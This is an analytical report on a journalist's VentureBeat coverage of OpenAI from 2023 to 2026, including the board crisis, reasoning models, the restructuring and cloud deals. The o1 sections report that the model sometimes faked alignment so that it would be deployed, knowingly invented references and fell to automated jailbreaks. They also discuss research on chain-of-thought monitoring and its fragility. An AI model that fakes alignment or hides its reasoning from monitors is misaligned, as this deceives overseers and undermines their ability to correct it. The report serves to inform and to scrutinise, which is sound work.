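# Michael Nuñez's reporting on OpenAI for VentureBeat, 2023 to 2026

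## Nuñez, VentureBeat and OpenAI in 2023

Michael Nuñez is an American technology journalist who was editorial director of VentureBeat, a trade publication for people who buy technology for businesses, from early 2023 until 2026. He wrote often about OpenAI, the San Francisco company behind ChatGPT. OpenAI tended to make safety claims in the same announcements that launched its products, so a trade reporter had to decide in each story how much space to give the safety claims and how much to give the product.

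Nuñez became VentureBeat's editorial director in early 2023, though his exact starting date is unclear. Roush (2023) announced the appointment on 1 April in *VentureBeat hires Nuñez as editorial director*, but Nuñez put it at around February in Big Valley Marketing's *Michael Nuñez, Editorial Director at VentureBeat*, a podcast interview from about autumn 2024. OpenAI released its GPT-4 model between those two dates, on 14 March. VentureBeat still listed Nuñez in May 2026 as the editor leading its coverage of artificial intelligence and enterprise data. Roush (2026) reported that he had left by 4 September in *VentureBeat editorial director departs*, a notice on Talking Biz News, a site that follows jobs in business journalism.

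Nuñez worked at Popular Science, Gizmodo, Mashable and Forbes before joining VentureBeat. His best-known work is his 2016 reporting for Gizmodo that a small team of young journalists, not software alone, chose the "trending" news that Facebook showed its users. His sources were former Facebook workers, some of whom alleged that the team had suppressed conservative news. A Senate inquiry followed. When Mashable hired him, Talking Biz News credited him with breaking the story. In 2020 he left journalism for about two years to do marketing for Playground Global, a venture capital firm, where his pitch to the partners was that the public wanted optimism about science and technology.

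Nuñez returned to journalism because OpenAI's ChatGPT impressed him. He told Big Valley Marketing that he tried it in November 2022 and thought it obvious from the first day that it would drive the next wave in Silicon Valley. He said he chose VentureBeat over a better-paid offer from another venture firm because VentureBeat was closer to AI. Readers of the OpenAI coverage he went on to oversee would want to know why he took the job, though it does not prove that his reporting was soft.

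VentureBeat's readers are mostly technology buyers. In 2023 the publication called itself "a digital town square for technical decision-makers" in a footer preserved in *OpenAI's leadership coup could slam brakes on growth*, AIPressRoom's repost of a VentureBeat story. In a job advert that Roush published as *VentureBeat seeks an enterprise AI reporter* (2026), VentureBeat wrote more specifically of large companies that choose AI suppliers based on reputation, price, their own requirements and pilot results, but cannot find reliable data on what similar companies chose or paid. These readers use a supplier's safety claims partly as product specifications, and a fight in its boardroom is a risk to their purchasing plans.

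An editorial director influences many stories that he does not write, so only a byline reliably shows that a story is Nuñez's. Even a bylined news report is not a statement of the reporter's opinions. Almost no VentureBeat story on OpenAI from 2023 can be attributed to him this way. The stories on the GPT-4 paper, the ChatGPT plugins and the board crisis either carry colleagues' bylines or survive without one. They are evidence of how the publication framed OpenAI while Nuñez was joining or running VentureBeat.

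The piece from 2023 that is certainly by Nuñez is his *Letter from the editor*, on generative AI in journalism. He wrote it after speaking on a San Francisco Press Club panel that Rachel Metz of Bloomberg moderated and then reported on. He later told Big Valley Marketing that the other panellists were worried about "hallucinations", the false statements that language models produce, so he decided to be "the pro AI guy". He told the audience that AI would touch every piece of content VentureBeat produced by the end of the year. He admitted that he had been exaggerating, partly in the hope that someone would tweet it, but said he still held the underlying view, perhaps more firmly.

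In the same interview he argued that AI would take over much of the drafting and organising of stories, making original quotes and well-placed sources more valuable. It seems fair to judge his own stories about OpenAI by their quotes and sources.

### A charity in charge of a business

In 2023, OpenAI was a nonprofit that controlled a for-profit company. The company sold the products, employed the staff and took investors' money, with a cap on what those investors could earn. The nonprofit's board governed both, and its duty was to OpenAI's mission, not to shareholders. That mission was to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits everyone. OpenAI defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. Microsoft held 49 percent of the for-profit company, as Crouse noted in *Sam Altman Officially Returns to OpenAI as CEO With New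 Board* (2023), but had no seat on the board. The board was also responsible for deciding when OpenAI had reached AGI, which mattered financially because Microsoft's licence covered only technology that fell short of it. This structure, which OpenAI reorganised in 2025, gave six people the power to dismiss the chief executive of a business then seeking investment at a $90 billion valuation.

### GPT-4 and the plugins

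OpenAI used safety figures to promote GPT-4. On its product page, *GPT-4* (2023), the company reported that it had spent six months making the model "safer and more aligned". It said the model complied with requests for forbidden material 82% less often than its predecessor, GPT-3.5, and was 40% more likely to give a factual answer.

Both figures came from OpenAI's internal evaluations, and both are relative. An 82% reduction would leave nine forbidden requests answered per thousand if GPT-3.5 had complied with 50, but 90 if it had complied with 500. A buyer can't tell from the percentage alone how often the new model complies. OpenAI's technical report on the model also left out its size, hardware and training method, and the company cited competition and safety as reasons. Sharon Goldman, not Nuñez, wrote VentureBeat's critical piece on that report.

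On 23 March, nine days after the launch, OpenAI announced plugins, which let ChatGPT look up current information, run computations and use outside services such as Expedia and OpenTable. VentureBeat's unsigned report treated this as a business story. Its main claim was that OpenAI was turning ChatGPT into a platform, much as Apple had done with the iPhone and its App Store. Its sources were OpenAI's blog post, an email from an Expedia press representative, and tweets by Sam Altman (OpenAI's chief executive) and two outside commentators.

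The story mentioned safety once, in a quotation from OpenAI that described plugins as tools with "safety as a core principle". Nobody in the story tested that description or explained what the principle required. That omission was odd in a story for readers who run corporate systems, because a model that can act through other companies' software can do more damage than one that only produces text. Altman called the plugins "very experimental still".

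### The board crisis

The board dismissed Altman on Friday 17 November 2023. It said he had been "not consistently candid" with the directors and made Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, interim chief executive, as Robison reported in *Sam Altman is out as OpenAI CEO* (2023). Carl Franzen wrote VentureBeat's report of the firing. The board also removed Greg Brockman, a co-founder, as its chair, and he quit that day. In a statement quoted in O'Brien's *OpenAI’s ex-chairman accuses board of going rogue in firing Altman* (2023), Brockman said he and Altman were "shocked and saddened".

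Of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees, 747 then signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the directors resigned. The signatories included Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, who as a director had helped remove Altman days earlier. By the night of 21 November OpenAI had agreed to take Altman back.

The board had given almost no detail, so most reporters, including VentureBeat's, first suggested a dispute over safety as the motive. The VentureBeat story that AIPressRoom reposted had the full headline "OpenAI's leadership coup could slam brakes on growth in favor of AI safety". The repost has no byline, and nothing links the story to Nuñez. The story portrayed Altman and Brockman as the leaders of the commercial side and Sutskever as the head of a faction increasingly alarmed by the pace of expansion. One grievance was that a surge of users after OpenAI's developer conference that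 month had reportedly left the research team short of servers.

Very little of this was VentureBeat's own reporting. The Information, a technology news site, had reported on a tense staff meeting at which Sutskever disputed the word "coup" and said the board was doing its duty to the nonprofit's mission. The claim that he and another director, Helen Toner, had lined up against Altman came from the journalist Kara Swisher. The article also drew descriptive detail from a long thread by the data scientist Jeremy Howard, who had opened it by saying that he had no inside information. The author hedged ("If this is true"), but the headline contained a forecast that proved wrong within five days.

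The Decoder's *OpenAI's leadership shakeup could signal a shift in focus* gave much the same explanation that weekend. It also cited The Information, so the agreement between the two outlets adds little support for it.

The other explanation was the board's own, that the directors had stopped believing what Altman told them. An account in Columbia Journalism Review suggests how the two explanations might be connected. Toner, a director of strategy at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, had written an academic paper on the risks of AI research. Altman reportedly confronted her about it, complaining that it was too hard on OpenAI and too kind to Anthropic, a rival founded by former OpenAI staff. He then allegedly tried to remove her from the board. Toner and Sutskever reportedly took the attempt as evidence that he did not have OpenAI's best interests at heart.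 In this account, the quarrel was about safety, but the directors lost trust in Altman because of how he behaved towards them.

Later evidence mostly favours the second explanation. In March 2024 the law firm WilmerHale, which had reviewed the dismissal for OpenAI's new board, attributed it to a breakdown of trust and not to concerns about product safety or the pace of development. OpenAI published only a summary of the review, and the new board had an interest in calm. But Toner, who had no such interest, also emphasised Altman's lack of candour when she gave her account that May. In an interview that Hetzner covered in *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired* (2024), she said that the directors had learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter, that Altman had not told them he owned OpenAI's start-up fund, and that he had given them inaccurate information about the company's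 few formal safety processes. In a 2025 deposition for Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, Sutskever confirmed that he had written a long memo for the independent directors accusing Altman of a pattern of lying.

Toner's point about the safety processes makes it hard to separate the explanations completely. A board whose purpose is to keep a technology safe depends on the chief executive for most of what it knows about the risks. If it cannot trust him, it cannot do that job, even if it agrees with him about every product. The evidence does not support the more dramatic explanation that Sutskever had glimpsed a dangerous breakthrough. "What did Ilya see?" became a common refrain online, according to Fortune (2024). When Sutskever left OpenAI in May 2024, he cited a personal project and praised the company's trajectory, although Daniel Kokotajlo, another researcher who had recently resigned,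 said he had lost confidence in it.

Altman formally returned as CEO on 29 November 2023 with a new three-member board, as Metz reported in *Sam Altman is officially reinstated as OpenAI’s CEO* (2023). Bret Taylor became chair and Larry Summers joined. Of the directors who had removed Altman, only Adam D'Angelo kept a seat. Microsoft gained a non-voting observer, according to Crouse.

The Scientific American opinion essay *OpenAI’s Soap Opera Collapse Bodes Ill for AI Benefiting Humanity* drew the bleakest conclusion, that investors and Microsoft now controlled OpenAI whatever its charter said, and that the nonprofit board was subordinate to Altman. This was legally wrong, because the nonprofit still governed the business and could in principle dismiss him again, but it was closer to the truth about who held power in practice. The directors had fired Altman, the strongest action available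 to them, and the staff, who had jobs waiting at Microsoft, had undone the decision in under a week.

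## Reasoning models and the warning about reading their thoughts, 2024 and 2025

On 12 September 2024, OpenAI released o1-preview, its first reasoning model. A reasoning model is a language model trained to work through a problem in written steps before it answers. Researchers call these steps its chain of thought. Customers could now pay for more computing on a hard question, and safety researchers could search the chain of thought for signs of bad behaviour.

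VentureBeat covered the commercial side of reasoning models in an October 2024 story about a talk by OpenAI researcher Noam Brown. The surviving copy has no byline, so this report attributes it only to VentureBeat. Nuñez covered the safety side in a July 2025 story about a joint research paper.

### Computing time at the moment of answering

Before o1, AI companies improved their models mainly by making them larger and training them for longer. Most of the expense came before customers used the models. Brown (2026), in the Stanford lecture slides *RL for LLMs*, put the cost of answering a ChatGPT query without reasoning at under a penny.

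A language model does roughly the same amount of computing for each word or word fragment it produces, so it can do more work on a hard question only by writing more before it answers. Each step it writes becomes input for the next, which lets it do a longer calculation than it could in one pass. OpenAI trained o1 to use these steps well, for example by finding a mistake or dropping an approach that isn't working.

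OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) showed that o1's accuracy on a mathematics exam rose steadily with the computing it spent on each answer. The chart used a logarithmic scale, so each equal gain in accuracy required multiplying the computing. OpenAI also had the model try each problem many times. It got 74% right with one try per problem, 83% by taking the most common of 64 answers, and 93% when a scoring program chose among 1,000. The exam had 15 questions, so going from one try to 1,000 added fewer than three correct answers.

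### The Noam Brown story

Brown gave his talk at the TED AI conference in San Francisco on 22 October 2024, and TED later released it as *AI Won't Plateau — if We Give It Time To Think*. His main example was Libratus, a poker program he had helped build as a doctoral student at Carnegie Mellon University. Poker researchers had been competing to build ever larger models, and Brown had made his own 100 times larger in three years, but that was not enough. According to his slides, an earlier program from the university, Claudico, lost to four professionals over 80,000 hands in 2015.

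Brown then found that letting the program compute for 20 seconds during a hand greatly improved its play. According to VentureBeat, he told the audience that the gain matched that from making the model 100,000 times larger and training it for 100,000 times longer. He first thought the result was a bug. Libratus's design helps explain it. The program prepared a rough strategy for the whole game in advance, then worked out a finer one for each hand as it played. Making the model larger spreads the extra computation over a vast number of situations that may never come up.

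VentureBeat's headline changed this to "100,000x more data". Brown's comparison was about model size and training time, not data, and Libratus computed its strategy by playing against itself, not by learning from recorded hands. The story quoted him correctly but suggested that businesses could get better results with fewer resources. That is misleading, because the method moves the cost from training to answering, and the customer pays for each answer. Later, the story said that o1 was slower and more expensive than earlier models.

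The poker result also doesn't carry over directly to o1. Poker has fixed rules and a clear score, which many business questions lack, so a program can calculate whether one move is better than another. Latent Space's *Scaling Test Time Compute to Multi-Agent Civilizations*, the notes to a 2025 interview with Brown, equated the gain from extra thinking time with that from making a model 1,000 to 10,000 times larger. VentureBeat gave no equivalent figure for o1. The notes added that the approach could only have worked after GPT-4, which implies that extra time does little for a weak language model.

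VentureBeat did report o1's exam score, 83% against 13% for GPT-4o, OpenAI's main model at the time. The exam was a qualifier for the International Mathematics Olympiad. Both numbers match the launch announcement, in which OpenAI (2024) credited the 83% to its "next model update". That meant the full o1, which customers could not yet buy. The research page gives the scores for all three models:

| Model | One try per problem | Most common answer of 64 tries | On sale in October 2024 |
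|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.3% | 13.4% | Yes |
| o1-preview | 44.6% | 56.7% | Yes |
| o1 | 74.4% | 83.3% | No |

The price in the story was also correct but was for a different model. VentureBeat attributed it to unnamed "reports", but OpenAI's *o1 Preview* page lists it as $15 per million input tokens and $60 per million output tokens (a token is a word or part of one). The $60 price was for o1-preview, which scored 44.6% on a single try, but a reader could easily have concluded that it was for the model that scored 83%. Voting would have cost far more. At 10,000 output tokens per answer, one answer would cost 60 cents and 64 would cost $38.40. *OpenAI Forges Chains of Thought*, a summary from the education company DeepLearning.AI, avoided the confusion by listing the results for o1 and o1-preview separately.

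For a technology buyer, the most useful part of the story was Brown's answer to people who doubted that anyone would wait minutes, or pay dollars, for a response. He asked the audience how much they would pay for a new cancer treatment. He argued that the right price depends on what the answer is worth. That is a sensible way to decide when to use a slow model, but Brown worked for the seller, and VentureBeat quoted no customer, competitor or independent tester.

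### What OpenAI had published about o1's safety

The Brown story did not mention safety testing, although OpenAI had published a good deal about it on launch day. The announcement led with a favourable result from a difficult test of resistance to "jailbreaks", prompts designed to make a model break its own rules. The o1-preview model scored 84 out of 100, and GPT-4o scored 22.

The system card, a longer safety report that OpenAI (2024) released the same day, was more mixed. Outside testers who used automated jailbreaks, which rework a refused request until the model complies, found that o1-preview resisted only 44% of the time. OpenAI rated the model's overall risk "medium", the highest level its rules allowed for release. One reason was that o1-preview could help experts plan how to reproduce a known biological threat, though OpenAI judged that it could not enable novices to create one.

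Two outside organisations had also tested o1-preview. Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behaviour in AI, gave the model goals that conflicted with its developers' wishes. During testing, the model sometimes did what the developers wanted so that they would deploy it. The scenarios were artificial and pushed the model hard towards its goal, and Apollo did not believe it could cause a catastrophe this way. Apollo still recommended monitoring the chain of thought in high-stakes uses. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do on their own, found o1-preview no better at such tasks than the best public model. But METR had only two weeks with an early version and could not confidently say how capable the model might become with better supporting software.

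The finding most relevant to VentureBeat's readers was that o1-preview sometimes made up sources, which would matter to a company considering o1 for scientific research, one of the uses in VentureBeat's story. OpenAI had GPT-4o check o1-preview's chains of thought and answers to about 100,000 synthetic prompts for deception, and it flagged 0.8% of them. In nearly half of those, the chain of thought contained evidence that the model knew its answer was wrong, typically because it was making up references it had no way to look up. The 0.8% is a rough estimate because the monitor had been right only 92% of the time on a small test set.

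Other outlets reported such findings. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Releases Its Highly Anticipated GPT-o1 Model* noted directly under its headline that the model sometimes knowingly gave incorrect answers. THE Journal's *OpenAI Launches 'Reasoning' AI Model Optimized for STEM* (2024) included the jailbreak scores. Both were launch-day reports, while VentureBeat was covering a talk six weeks later, where safety may not have come up. But VentureBeat went beyond the talk to add o1's price and a comparison with Google's models, so a sentence on safety would also have fit.

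OpenAI had also proposed reading the chain of thought as a safety measure. It explained on its research page that this would work only if it did not train the model to make its chain of thought comply with company policies or please users. It would therefore hide the raw text from customers and show them a summary. Besides user experience and the option of monitoring, OpenAI cited "competitive advantage" as a reason for hiding the text. An outsider cannot tell whether safety or competition mattered more.

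### The joint paper and Nuñez's story

Ten months later, 41 researchers argued in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) that the opportunity OpenAI had described might not last. They proposed that automated monitors read a model's chain of thought and flag suspicious behaviour, so that developers can block an action or examine it more closely. Models that misbehaved in tests had often written down what they were doing.

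The paper gives two reasons why this can work. On hard tasks, a model may need to write out its steps. Within a single pass, information moves through the network's layers in one direction, so a long calculation has to go through the written text. On easier tasks, a model may write out its reasoning from habit. Korbak and colleagues had more confidence in monitoring when a model needs to write, because a habit can change. They also warned that even a model that needs to write might leave out something relevant, and that some harmful actions may take little reasoning.

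The researchers worried that ordinary development decisions, such as changing how models are trained or adopting designs that reason more without words, could make the written steps less readable or less informative. They recommended that developers measure how well monitors can read each model, publish the results and consider them when deciding whether to release it. For instance, a company might go back to an earlier version of a model if training had made its steps harder to follow. The researchers made no recommendation on showing the chain of thought to users, because a company worried about its reputation might then train the model to write text that looks safe. They wanted monitoring only as an addition to other safety work.

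Nuñez's VentureBeat story, *OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic Sound Alarm*, covered most of this accurately. He explained why hard tasks force models to write out their reasoning, described several ways the method could fail, and reported that the authors did not want it to replace other safeguards. The story had little of the Brown article's business framing and included no prices, product comparisons or advice to buyers.

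His sourcing was thin, with quotations only from the paper and from social media posts by two of its authors, Jakub Pachocki and Bowen Baker of OpenAI. He called Pachocki OpenAI's chief technology officer, but Pachocki had been its chief scientist since succeeding Ilya Sutskever in 2024. He also called Baker a lead author, but Baker was one of three senior authors. The story does not mention the joint first authors, Tomek Korbak of the UK AI Security Institute and Mikita Balesni of Apollo Research. Readers heard about an industry-wide concern mostly from employees of one company. The story included Pachocki's remark that the idea had influenced the design of OpenAI's reasoning models since o1-preview.

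The headline was less accurate than the text. We Count's library entry, *OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic Sound Alarm*, shows that the headline continued with a quotation, "We May Be Losing the Ability to Understand AI", which appears in neither the paper nor the story. The headline also attributed the alarm to the three companies, while the paper's first page states that it represents its authors' individual views and not necessarily those of their institutions. Of the 41 authors, 22 worked for the three companies. Nuñez's opening did refer to "scientists" from the companies, but it placed all of the more than 40 researchers at those three and Meta, which together employed 23 of them.

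The headline has some justification. Pachocki and Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, were among the authors, and Baker wrote that researchers at many prominent institutions had reached a consensus. People that senior probably wouldn't have signed a paper their employers strongly opposed. But readers can reasonably ask a company that issues a warning what it will change, and a paper signed by some of its staff doesn't commit it to anything. Al-Sibai's headline, *Top AI Researchers Concerned They're Losing the Ability to Understand*, was equally alarming but attributed the concern to researchers, although that article also placed them all at the big companies.

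Nuñez also made the warning more urgent than the paper did. He wrote that the window could close "forever — and soon", but Korbak and colleagues gave no timetable. Near the end of the article, he attributed to Baker the idea that this might be the last chance to understand what AI systems are thinking. Nothing he quoted from Baker goes that far, though Baker had called the method "extremely fragile".

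Nuñez's best decision in the story was to end with evidence against the method. Anthropic researchers had slipped hints about the answers into questions and checked whether models mentioned using them. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so 25% of the time, and R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, 39%. Nuñez presented this as "competing research", which was not quite right, because Korbak and colleagues cited the study as a known limitation and four of its authors had also worked on the joint paper. Korbak and colleagues noted that tests of this kind usually involve simple questions and do not show whether a model writes out its reasoning from habit or because it needs to. The low percentages are therefore a good reason to distrust monitoring on easy tasks, but much weaker evidence about hard ones.

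Later work has made the warning look justified. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) reported that newer models' ability to work without written steps was already casting doubt on monitoring them by reading their reasoning. It also reported that explicit training for monitorability improved it, though how long the gains last is still unclear.

### Launch stories and safety stories

OpenAI released several models around the time of these two stories, including GPT-4o in May 2024, the full o1 in December 2024, GPT-4.5 in February 2025 and GPT-5 in August 2025. None of VentureBeat's stories on these launches has a confirmed Nuñez byline. In May 2026, his VentureBeat author page listed only his ten latest stories, which were too recent to cover these launches. The July 2025 story is therefore his only confirmed piece on OpenAI's models from this period.

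There is a reasonable case for focusing launch stories mainly on how useful a model is to business readers. Buyers have to decide whether a model is worth its price, and a brief safety passage may only repeat the company's best number. THE Journal reported that o1-preview had scored 84 on a jailbreak test, but readers would not have guessed from that score that automated attacks usually succeeded. A separate story leaves room to explain a difficult idea and report contrary evidence, as Nuñez did in July 2025.

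The buyer may never read the separate story, or may read it after signing the contract. Nine months passed between VentureBeat's report on Brown's talk and Nuñez's story on the paper. Covering the subjects separately can also leave out facts that belong to both. Neither story mentioned that OpenAI hid o1's raw chain of thought from its customers, so a company that bought the model could not do the monitoring itself.

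The case for separate stories seems strongest for open research questions, such as whether chains of thought will stay readable, because a buyer can do little about them. It is weak for findings about how the product behaves, such as invented references and successful jailbreaks. These affect what a model is worth to a business, so they belonged in the Brown story as much as the model's price did.

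## The restructuring, the cloud deals and the products of 2025 and 2026

Between December 2024 and October 2025, OpenAI replaced the corporate structure under which its board had dismissed Altman. Nuñez has no confirmed byline on a story about any of the three steps. His confirmed reporting on OpenAI's corporate affairs begins in April 2026, when the company rewrote its contract with Microsoft and started selling its models through Amazon.

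### How OpenAI restructured

On 27 December 2024 OpenAI set out a plan to turn its business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company that must weigh a stated public purpose along with its shareholders' interests. Ghaffary reported in *OpenAI considers morphing into a for-profit business that risks triggering Elon Musk* (2024) that the plan would create a more conventional money-making company with a nonprofit arm beside it. The nonprofit would give up control of the business and receive shares in it.

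OpenAI's main stated reason for the restructuring was that it would make raising capital easier, according to SiliconANGLE (2024). Under the existing structure, investors had reportedly signed an agreement advising them to view their investment "in the spirit of a donation". OpenAI also promised that the nonprofit would become one of the best funded in history, with its own staff and charitable projects.

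Those projects were to be in fields such as health care, education and science. The Decoder (2024) reported that Jan Leike, who had co-led OpenAI's research on controlling very advanced AI before leaving the company, called them "much less ambitious" than its mission of ensuring that AGI benefits everyone. He wanted the nonprofit to fund AI governance, safety research and efforts to soften AI's effects on jobs. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy adviser, made a similar complaint about the projects.

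Critics also wrote to the attorneys general of California, where OpenAI is based, and Delaware, where it is incorporated. State attorneys general supervise charities, so these two could have challenged the plan in court. According to ProMarket (2025), the critics argued that OpenAI had not explained how the restructuring would advance its founding purpose, and that the plan would remove the safeguards holding the company to that purpose.

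On 5 May 2025 OpenAI agreed that its nonprofit would keep control of the business, which would still become a public benefit corporation. Fortune (2025) reported that Altman told employees the decision followed discussions with civic leaders and the offices of both attorneys general.

OpenAI completed its restructuring on 28 October 2025. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, held shares worth about $130 billion. ICT Business' *OpenAI Completes Split into Two Entities* put the stake at 26%, with a warrant for more shares if the company reaches a valuation milestone. Microsoft held 27%, worth about $135 billion, according to Fortune (2025). Both stakes imply that the whole company was worth roughly $500 billion.

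The critics had won the formal argument about control, since the Foundation governs the company despite owning only about a quarter of it. In *Built to benefit everyone* (2025), Taylor, the board's chair, called this the strongest "mission-focused governance in the industry". However, he was judging his own company, and its staff had forced the nonprofit board to back down in 2023.

Whether the nonprofit lost value depends on how much OpenAI eventually earns. Under the old structure, it was entitled to everything above the cap on investors' returns. If the cap allowed investors and staff $500 billion in total and the business paid out $2 trillion, the nonprofit would have received $1.5 trillion under the old structure, but a 26% stake would bring it $520 billion. With the same cap and a payout of only $500 billion, the old structure could have left the nonprofit with nothing, while the stake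 would bring it $130 billion. The nonprofit therefore gave up the most in the case OpenAI was founded to prepare for, in which AGI makes the company enormously valuable.

Taylor said the Foundation would first commit $25 billion to health and "AI resilience", by which he meant technical work to increase AI's benefits and reduce its risks. The resilience work is fairly close to what Leike had asked for.

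Nuñez was following OpenAI closely that month, but he focused on its products. He counts three VentureBeat pieces from October 2025 as his work, two on OpenAI's developer conference and one on the hardware device that Altman was developing with Jony Ive, Apple's former design chief. One headline called ChatGPT "the new App Store", the same comparison VentureBeat had used for plugins in 2023. (He also counts the October 2024 story on Noam Brown's talk as his, so he probably wrote it.) His three confirmed OpenAI stories from the following spring include neither OpenAI's reasons for restructuring nor the critics' objections.

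### The amended Microsoft agreement

Microsoft first invested in OpenAI in 2019 and had put in more than $13 billion by 2026. In return, Microsoft's Azure became the only cloud service through which OpenAI could sell API access to its models. An API lets a customer's own software send requests to a model. A company that kept its data and programs on Amazon's cloud could not buy access to OpenAI's models there. Microsoft and OpenAI ended that exclusivity on 27 April 2026, and Nuñez covered the change the same day in *Microsoft and OpenAI gut their exclusive deal*.

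The new contract replaced terms that the companies had agreed only six months earlier, as part of the restructuring. The announcements by OpenAI (2025) and OpenAI (2026) allow a direct comparison:

| | October 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's licence to models and products | Through 2032, including models built after AGI; exclusive until AGI | Through 2032; non-exclusive |
| Where OpenAI can sell API products | Azure only, until AGI | Any cloud, but products normally ship first on Azure |
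| OpenAI's payments to Microsoft | A share of revenue until an expert panel verifies AGI | The same share through 2030, up to a total cap |
| Microsoft's payments to OpenAI | A share of revenue | None |
| Role of AGI | OpenAI declares it and an independent panel verifies it | Not mentioned |

Nuñez reported the new terms almost entirely correctly. He put OpenAI's payments at 20% of revenue, a figure from press reports. The companies disclosed only that the percentage had not changed. He also noticed that they had left "first on Azure" vague, so that it could mean months of exclusivity or none. He wrote that OpenAI "echoed" Microsoft's framing, but the companies had published the same text, so his two quotations are from one joint statement.

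He made a more serious mistake about AGI. He wrote that Microsoft's licence now ran to 2032 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", but in the announcement that phrase describes OpenAI's payments to Microsoft. The companies had already agreed to the 2032 date in October 2025, in a contract that Nuñez's story doesn't mention.

The misplaced quotation obscured one of Microsoft's main gains. Under the October terms, OpenAI could have stopped sharing revenue once the panel verified AGI. It must now keep paying through 2030, or until it reaches the cap, regardless of what its models can do. In listing what each side won, Nuñez credits Microsoft with several more years of payments but not with this protection.

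He also wrote that the old clause gave OpenAI a financial reason never to declare AGI. The October terms suggest that OpenAI instead had a good deal to gain from declaring it, because verified AGI would have ended both its payments to Microsoft and Azure's exclusivity. That was presumably why Microsoft wanted an independent panel to check any declaration.

#### What Nuñez thought had caused it

Nuñez attributed the new contract to Amazon's money and ruled out a disagreement about "AI safety or corporate governance". In February 2026 Amazon had agreed to invest up to $50 billion in OpenAI, $15 billion immediately and the rest on conditions that neither company specified. OpenAI promised to spend another $100 billion over eight years with Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business. It also made AWS the only outside distributor of Frontier, OpenAI's new platform for building AI agents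 (programs that carry out tasks with little supervision).

On the day of that announcement, Microsoft insisted that Azure was still the exclusive cloud for "stateless" OpenAI APIs and that OpenAI would continue to host Frontier on Azure. A stateless API keeps nothing between requests, so the customer's software has to send the relevant history each time. OpenAI and Amazon were building a "stateful" service, which would keep a record of an agent's earlier work. The Financial Times reported in March that Microsoft was considering legal action.

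This is the best-supported part of the story. Nuñez had public statements from both sides that contradicted each other, and a leaked memo, reported by The Verge, in which OpenAI's revenue chief, Denise Dresser, complained that the Microsoft partnership had limited sales to large companies. But he overstated the case when he wrote that the contract "almost certainly prohibited" the Amazon deal. The October terms let OpenAI sell products other than APIs on any cloud, so the dispute depended partly on whether Frontier and the stateful service counted as API products. Nuñez quoted no lawyer on that question, and the full contract is not public.

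He also tended to make the change sound more sudden than it was. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI and Microsoft revise the terms of their AI partnership* (2026) counted at least three revisions since the start of 2025, and noted that Microsoft had stopped being OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider in January 2025. Only the API restriction remained. Foley, in *Microsoft, OpenAI Amend Their Agreement Again* (2026), pointed out that OpenAI already had deals with AWS and Google Cloud, and described the amendment as Microsoft's "official permission". Her account fits the sequence of events better than Nuñez's description of a "sweeping overhaul". His headline is still fair, because the API restriction was the part that mattered most to companies buying through a cloud provider.

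Nuñez concluded that large customers would benefit first, which seems right, although he overstated their old problem when he wrote that companies had "essentially one option: Azure". They could also buy from OpenAI directly, and an engineer quoted in the same story said his team mostly did so. Nuñez's other conclusion, that OpenAI no longer needed Microsoft more than Microsoft needed it, is harder to accept. OpenAI won the freedom to sell anywhere, but Microsoft stopped paying OpenAI, ensured that AGI would not end its own income and kept a 27% stake.

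#### The AGI clause

The story does discuss governance, in a section on the disappearance of the AGI clause. Nuñez explained that the original clause was meant to keep an extremely capable system under the nonprofit board's control and out of commercial use. He thought fixed dates and a payment cap had replaced it, and that AGI had become "more of a marketing slogan than a technical benchmark". Axios' *OpenAI's new Microsoft deal opens door to Amazon* (2026) also presented the end of the clause as one of the main changes.

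His evidence about what this meant for accountability was weak. He cited a post on X by Andrew Curran, who follows OpenAI's governance, showing that the company had removed its definition of AGI from its website. He also quoted an unnamed commenter who said removing the definition removed the accountability. The story includes no comment from OpenAI, the Foundation or a specialist in nonprofit law.

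It also leaves out the restructuring. Readers learn that Microsoft owned about 27% of OpenAI's for-profit business, but not that the Foundation owned 26% and still controlled the business. They therefore cannot tell whether the board had lost its authority over advanced AI or only a contractual right against Microsoft. The published terms support only the second reading. The Foundation could still, in principle, tell the company not to sell a model, but the arrival of AGI would no longer automatically change Microsoft's rights.

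### Amazon starts selling OpenAI's models

The next day AWS announced it would sell OpenAI's models through Bedrock, its service for renting AI models from several developers. Nuñez attended the event in San Francisco and wrote VentureBeat's *Amazon’s OpenAI gambit signals a new phase in the cloud wars*. GPT-5.4 was available immediately to a limited group of customers, and GPT-5.5 was to follow. Axios' *OpenAI to make its models available via Amazon's servers* (2026) gives the same account. AWS also offered Codex, OpenAI's coding agent.

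The story contains more original reporting than the Microsoft one. Nuñez interviewed Anthony Liguori, a senior AWS engineer who had led the technical work. Liguori explained that AWS would offer the ordinary stateless APIs as well as the stateful service, so customers could move existing programs to AWS without rewriting them. Microsoft had said in February that only Azure could offer the stateless APIs.

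Liguori also explained AWS's Bedrock Managed Agents. An agent consists of a model and a "harness", the software that carries out the model's requests to use tools and controls when to condense its working history. A developer can give a general model a list of tools and instructions, and it will use them correctly most of the time. OpenAI instead trained its models with the harness they would use, rewarding them for good results. Liguori compared this to a sports team practising the same plays until they become automatic. Nuñez said the gain in reliability "matters enormously" for companies that let agents handle payments or medical data, but he gave no error rates for either kind of agent to show how large the gain was.

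Liguori told Nuñez that the machines running GPT-5.4 had "zero operator access", meaning that no person could log in and see a customer's data. Nuñez called this a bold claim that companies' security chiefs would examine, but he did not ask an outside expert about it. If the claim is true, it protects data from Amazon's staff, but it does not stop an agent from misusing the access a customer has given it. The other safeguards in the story were more relevant to that risk. AWS would apply the customer's existing rules about who can use which systems, and it would log each action an agent took, which helps a company find out what went wrong, though often only afterwards.

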